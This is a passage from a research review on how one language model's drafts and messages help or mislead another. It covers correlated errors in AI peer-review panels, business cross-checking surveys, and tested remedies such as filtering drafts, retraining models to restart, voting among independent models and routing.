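However, the tests may have made a model's own replies look less useful than they are in a live conversation, where the user reacts to what the model wrote. Both tests kept the messages that users had written in response to the logged replies. A complaint about "the second one" makes sense after the original list of references, but perhaps not after a different model's list.

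### Better-rated and correct are not the same

GPT-5 judged the replies partly on accuracy, but it had no answer key. One of the researchers checked 80 of its verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality, so its verdicts seem a fair substitute for that researcher's opinion, but they are a weaker guide to correctness. Kim and colleagues showed that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes itself, and GPT-5 may well share some of GPT-5.2's. Any bias towards its own company's models should not have affected the verdicts, because the two replies in each comparison came from the same model.

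To test models on questions with known answers, Huang, Choshen and colleagues used 103 GSM8K problems and revealed the details of each over several messages. Models solve far fewer problems in this format than when they get the whole question at once. Deleting the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the recovered cases, a model that could see its earlier replies had invented a missing detail early on and kept building on it. In another, it had carried a flawed argument forward until it declared the problem impossible. These are examples of contextual drag without a planted error. However, the format makes such errors more likely, because a model that attempts a solution before it has all the facts will usually get it wrong.

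The researchers also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to estimate how often earlier replies contaminate later ones in real chats. It examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common type, GPT-5.2 continued the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had since asked for something else. The next most common types were reused code that was wrong for the new request and repeated factual errors.

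Longer contexts can make models perform worse whatever they contain, so the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and reran the flagged cases of the three main types. All 96 problems disappeared. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but the result was partly to be expected, because a model can hardly carry over a false claim that is no longer there, and some of the problems would probably have disappeared in a second attempt even with the original history. The 14.3% figure also covers only harm. It leaves out the replies that the history improved, so it doesn't show whether the user would have been better off without the history.

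### Panels of AI reviewers

Peer review provides natural drafts on a larger scale, along with a record of what people decided. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They then took the models through the rest of the process: the authors' rebuttal, a discussion among reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews.

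Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But a panel of eight models was only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

By the earlier formula for the effective number of independent models, this takes little correlation. Suppose each model is as good as one human reviewer and human reviewers' errors are independent. Eight models would then be worth three humans if the average correlation between the models were 0.24, and 2.4 humans if it were 0.33. Human reviewers' errors are in fact correlated too, so the correlation between the models would have to be somewhat higher to produce the same equivalences.

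Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. It also reports that the shared errors persisted into the final decision, and that none of six remedies both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Models in benchmark debates conform in a similar way.

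In the last step, nine models acted as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human ones. All nine recommended accepting one paper that the conference had rejected after reading its AI reviews, but most of them rejected it when given the human reviews.

These rates count only the submissions on which all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference, so they are not error rates for a single model. Nine independent coin tosses would all go against the conference just 0.2% of the time, so the adjudicators made very similar decisions even when they read human reviews. Some of this agreement is expected, because conferences make some odd decisions that nine sensible readers may all disagree with.

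The comparison also favours the human reviews because the real area chairs read them before deciding. A model given those reviews has much of the evidence behind the decision it is supposed to match, while a model given AI reviews does not. Part of the gap between 5.8% and 11.2% would therefore exist even if the AI reviews were just as good. A fairer test would give the models a second set of human reviews that the area chairs had never seen.

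### Whether the human verdict is the right one

All of these results use human judgment as the standard. The eight models together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, but this measure doesn't count weaknesses that only the models found.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts. Editors and authors had judged the experts' reviews unusually good, but King and Worthington found the AI reviews better on every measure they could devise. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

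If King and Worthington are right, some of the disagreement between the models and the humans in the conference study may arise because the models' reviews are better. But their result is about the quality of reviews, and the panel's problem is that its members repeat one another. Eight excellent reviews are worth little more than one if they all overlook the same flaw, at least as far as that flaw is concerned.

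*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* supports the concern about repetition. It compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and finds that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, both on the same paper and across papers. It also finds that AI reviewers can give a paper significantly higher scores after a language model rewrites it. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a paper clearer, but the upstream model can change the downstream model's verdict without any new research.

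The largest deployment so far avoids most of these problems by using one AI reviewer instead of a panel. King and Worthington describe how the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The AI review can raise a point that the human reviewers missed, and there is no second model to repeat it.

### Cross-checking in companies and products

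Some UK business leaders have also begun to check one model with another, according to a survey by the research company GWI reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). Leaders have reason to check, since 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses as a result. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of them, but that figure covers any use of AI, not just cross-checking.

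None of these numbers measures whether the second model catches the mistakes. Comparing companies that cross-check with those that don't wouldn't settle it either, because a company that has lost money to a bad answer is probably more likely to start checking. A company could find out by sending a random half of its drafts to a second model and having experts grade all the final versions without knowing which ones the model had reviewed. To find out whether seeing the draft helps, the company would also have to send some requests to the second model without a draft.

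The last comparison matters most when the figures come from a company that sells the review feature, because the company chooses the baseline. Xiang and colleagues found a gain when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs. That gain would look impressive in a product announcement that left out how well Claude did alone.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues note that the widely used coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use methods such as discarding old tool results and reasoning, or summarising the early part of a conversation when it grows too long. These products may do this partly because old output could harm accuracy, but cost and speed are reasons enough, so the practice alone is not evidence that a shorter context makes answers more accurate.

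## Tests of ways to keep the benefit and limit the harm

The simplest protection against wrong drafts is to delete every draft. The downstream model is then as accurate as it would be alone and needs no extra computation, but it loses the help of correct drafts. A remedy that keeps drafts is worth the extra computation only if it gives higher accuracy than deletion across the full mix of correct and wrong drafts, but most tests focus on the wrong ones.

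### Cleaning the draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways for a model to clean a draft before using it. In rewriting, the model corrects the draft in one call, then solves the problem with the corrected draft in a second call. Filtering takes three calls. The model first plans an approach from the question alone, without working anything out. It then picks the steps of the draft that look correct and fit the plan, and finally solves the problem with only those steps in its context.

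All the drafts in this test were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with uncleaned and cleaned drafts. The final prompt was the same for both.

| Model | GPQA: alone | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered | HMMT 2025: alone | Wrong draft | Rewritten | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
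| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 | 63.1 | 51.2 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 | 49.7 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 | 42.3 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| Average | 54.8 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 54.4 | 59.2 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 57.5 |

Filtering recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on GPQA, while rewriting recovered little. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the wrong draft also misleads the model during rewriting. Filtering has the advantage of using a plan that the draft could not influence, and on a multiple-choice test it probably also removes the wrong answer letter.

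The results vary a lot between models and tests. With filtering, Nemotron-32B scored well above its solo accuracy on HMMT 2025, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 13 points below its own. Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% on GPQA with one filtered draft and 31.7% with two.

Scores above solo accuracy don't show that the cleaned draft was useful, because rewriting it is another attempt at the problem. Part of GPT-OSS-120B's gain on HMMT 2025 may therefore come from the extra computation. Cleaning at least doubles the computation needed for inference, and the model has to repeat it for every draft. On average, cleaning only brought the models back to about the accuracy they would have had if the drafts had been deleted, which takes no extra computation. Its value therefore depends on how much of the benefit of correct drafts it preserves, which this test did not measure.

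Moving the question to the start of the prompt takes no extra compute, but it is less reliable. When the prompt included a wrong draft and an instruction to verify it, moving the question raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 35.7% to 42.5% on GPQA but lowered it from 81.0% to 55.5% on CRUXEval-I.

### Training a model to start again

Some models do badly even after they correctly reject a draft, so Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to abandon a rejected draft completely. They collected solutions to 40,000 mathematics problems from five open models and used a program to check each final answer. GPT-OSS-20B then reviewed the solutions, and the researchers kept only the reviews that reached the right verdict.

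The model learned to imitate 40,000 constructed examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. In the examples with wrong drafts, the model's review came first, then a sentence saying that the model needed to think about the problem again, then reasoning from a separate, successful attempt in which it had never seen the draft. In the examples with correct drafts, the review led straight to the draft's answer.

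The last column below gives the share of correct drafts above which the training does more harm than good, calculated from the other figures.

| Problems | Alone, before training | Wrong draft, before → after | Correct draft, before → after | Training helps only below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% | 51% correct |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% | 7% correct |
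| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% | 19% correct |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% | 19% correct |

The gain was large only on AIME 2024. On the other three sets, training raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points with wrong drafts and lowered it by 25 to 28 points with correct ones. On three of the four sets, the trained model did worse with a correct draft than the untrained model did with no draft. On AIME 2024, 72% of the anchor models' drafts were correct, and with that mix, training would lower accuracy from about 58% to 48%.

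This is surprising because half of the examples taught the model to adopt correct answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may now discard drafts too readily or use too much of its reasoning to check them. Counting how often it rejects correct drafts would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Training with planted errors

Nam and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning and added wrong answers to the training prompts, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. The model had to reach the right answer despite them. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model the same way but without the wrong answers.

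They trained three small models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and tested them on ARC, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. In separate runs they trained on ToMBench, which asks what people know or intend, and tested on that and two other sets about social situations. These are the scores in percent with three wrong replies in the conversation, after ordinary training and then after training with errors:

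| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (trained) | 70.9 → 88.3 | 83.7 → 89.3 | 95.2 → 94.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.4 → 17.0 | 15.6 → 16.9 | 64.4 → 62.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 → 33.8 | 19.2 → 22.2 | 16.2 → 17.7 |
| ToMBench (trained) | 29.0 → 69.5 | 48.5 → 69.0 | 45.0 → 71.0 |
| SocialIQA | 45.5 → 61.8 | 55.8 → 62.2 | 54.4 → 62.5 |
| MotiveBench | 0.0 → 57.1 | 34.6 → 56.7 | 42.5 → 62.1 |

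The paper reports average relative gains of 43% (about 16 percentage points) when the errors were earlier replies and 60% (about 20 points) when they came from the user. The training carried over well to unfamiliar social questions, but much less to unfamiliar questions about science and other academic subjects. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, gained nothing on average on the first three tests.

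The training also did not remove the harm. Afterward, Qwen3-4B answered 45.5% of the GPQA questions correctly without planted replies and 17.7% with three.

Oddly, the trained Gemma model scored higher on GPQA with planted wrong replies (33.8%) than without them (14.1%). It may have learned to avoid whatever answer it is shown, since ruling out one wrong option of four and guessing among the rest would give about 33%. If so, a correct draft would now mislead it. Either this habit or better judgment could explain the reported gains, because they all come from prompts with wrong answers.

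### Choosing when to consult other models

A system can also limit the harm by getting help only when the base model seems unsure. Shen and Yao (2026) built such a system around Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. While the base model reasons, the system extracts an intermediate answer at a point where the model is confident. If the intermediate answer matches the model's final answer, the system returns that answer.

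If the base model's two answers differ, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini each solve the question without seeing either answer. If at least two of them agree on a new answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns whichever of the base model's answers gets more votes.

The system consulted the other models on about 17% of questions. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. On MuSiQue, for example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. In another system, four models read one another's answers, revised their own and then voted. It was about 1 point less accurate on average than the first system and used about 40% more tokens.

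However, consultation can't explain all of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 51.0% to 59.6%, or 17 more correct answers, but the system consulted the other models on only four questions. The rest may come from differences between two runs of the base model. Without GPQA, the average gains are 2.1 and 2.5 points.

The system also used about 2.6 times as many tokens as the base model alone, even on GPQA. Most of the extra tokens must therefore come from something other than the consultations, probably extracting the intermediate answers. The main comparison leaves out the most relevant baseline, one of the three outside models answering every question by itself.

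#### Copies of the base model

Shen and Yao then replaced the three outside models with three fresh attempts by Qwen3-8B, the base model. The table shows the number of correct answers on the questions that triggered a consultation.

| Test | Questions | Three other models | Three attempts by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 43 | 24 | 22 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 26 | 14 | 5 |
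| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 106 | 58 | 26 |

They explain the difference with a quantity they call the truth margin:

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the voters' average accuracy on a question, and κ is the share of their wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. The margin is therefore the expected vote share of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong answer. Suppose p is 40%. If 90% of the wrong votes go to one answer, the margin is −14 points, and adding more voters of the same kind makes that answer more likely to win. If 50% do, the margin is +10 points and more voters help. Fresh attempts by one model don't change p or κ, so they can't turn a negative margin into a positive one.

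Different models can raise the margin by making different mistakes or by being more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. On both sets of linked-fact questions, the outside models were right on every question that the copies got right, which looks more like higher accuracy than complementary strengths. A fairer test would use different models with the same solo accuracy as Qwen3-8B.

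#### Solving or judging

The outside models did worse when they judged the base model's reasoning instead of solving the question. Shen and Yao showed them two lines of reasoning, one ending in the intermediate answer and one in the final answer, and had them vote for one. They chose the longer, final one over 90% of the time. On MuSR, when only the intermediate answer was correct, they chose it 5.6% of the time. Their votes were right on 16 of the 43 questions (calculated from the published percentages), compared with 24 when they solved the questions themselves. Part of this difference arises because a judge can't propose a third answer.

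### Answering first, or skipping the handoff

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the plausible idea that a model would resist a wrong draft better if it had already worked out its own answer. The downstream models received another model's message along with evidence of their own, such as text passages or the layout of a database. Across five models and five benchmarks, the message made them abandon 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 answers that they could get right from the evidence alone.

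Letting the downstream model answer before it saw the message preserved the benefit of correct messages but did not restore its use of the evidence when the message was wrong. Explicitly telling it to prioritize the evidence did not help either.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, also had models answer first, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and had them answer again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct first answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers disagreed with one another. Answering first clearly wasn't enough to prevent the harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helped, because there was no condition without a first answer.

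*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It found that when a model changes its answer in a debate, the new answer is often fixed after the model reads its peers' messages but before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning then seems to elaborate on the decision instead of testing it. An independent first answer may be more useful if the system compares it with the draft by a fixed rule, such as a vote, rather than asking the same model to reconsider.

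Routing sends the question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, without a draft from another model. Ning and colleagues' results support this when the stronger model would otherwise review a weaker one's work. Routing needs one call instead of two, but the designer must know which model is stronger on that kind of question.

No experiment here compares routing with answering first. The closest is a test by Gong and colleagues on questions where the message was known to be wrong. On BIRD, which asks for database queries, removing the message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, and giving the question to a different model without the message added another 10.9. On a set of MuSiQue questions, removing the message added 6.7 points and changing the model added another 24.1.

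These gains depend on knowing which messages are wrong. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. To make up for that loss, at least 66% of the removed messages would have to be wrong on BIRD and 94% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where removing a wrong message raised accuracy by only 1.7 points.

### Resisting wrong drafts without ignoring right ones

The four models in the experiment by Qu and colleagues show how closely resistance and openness can go together:

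| Model | Correct first answers abandoned when all peers were wrong | Wrong first answers corrected when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time, and Gemma-2-9B, which was the hardest to mislead, was also the hardest to correct. The comparison covers only four models, and the peers gave no reasons that could help a model tell a right answer from a wrong one. But a final instruction to reflect had a similar effect, making the models less willing to change their answers in general rather than more selective about which ones to change.

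Shen and Yao found the same trade-off when they tried to reduce their judges' preference for longer reasoning by replacing the two lines of reasoning with summaries of about equal length. On MuSR, the judges then chose a correct intermediate answer in 33.3% of cases, up from 5.6%, but a correct final answer in 68.8%, down from 93.8%. Overall, the judges got one more question right with the summaries.

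Avoiding the trade-off requires information about whether the particular draft is right. When Gong and colleagues told the downstream model exactly where the error was, accuracy rose more than it did after a general warning, while pointing to the wrong place did not help. Locating the error required the answer key. In programming, running the code can provide information about errors without an answer key. In İşcan's tests, small models given the result of running their failed program recovered the success rate they had when starting fresh.

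Of the remedies tested, a vote among models that never see the draft comes closest to avoiding the trade-off between keeping a draft's benefit and limiting its harm. This prevents a wrong draft from misleading the voters while still letting a correct one win. But voting takes more computation and loses any useful steps in a draft whose final answer is wrong. Routing gives up the draft altogether, which loses little when a strong model would have read a weak one's work. Filtering might keep useful steps while discarding errors, but this is unproven because it hasn't been tested on correct drafts. Training a model to restart clearly doesn't avoid the trade-off, and training with planted errors could fail in the same way if the model learns to distrust every answer it is shown.
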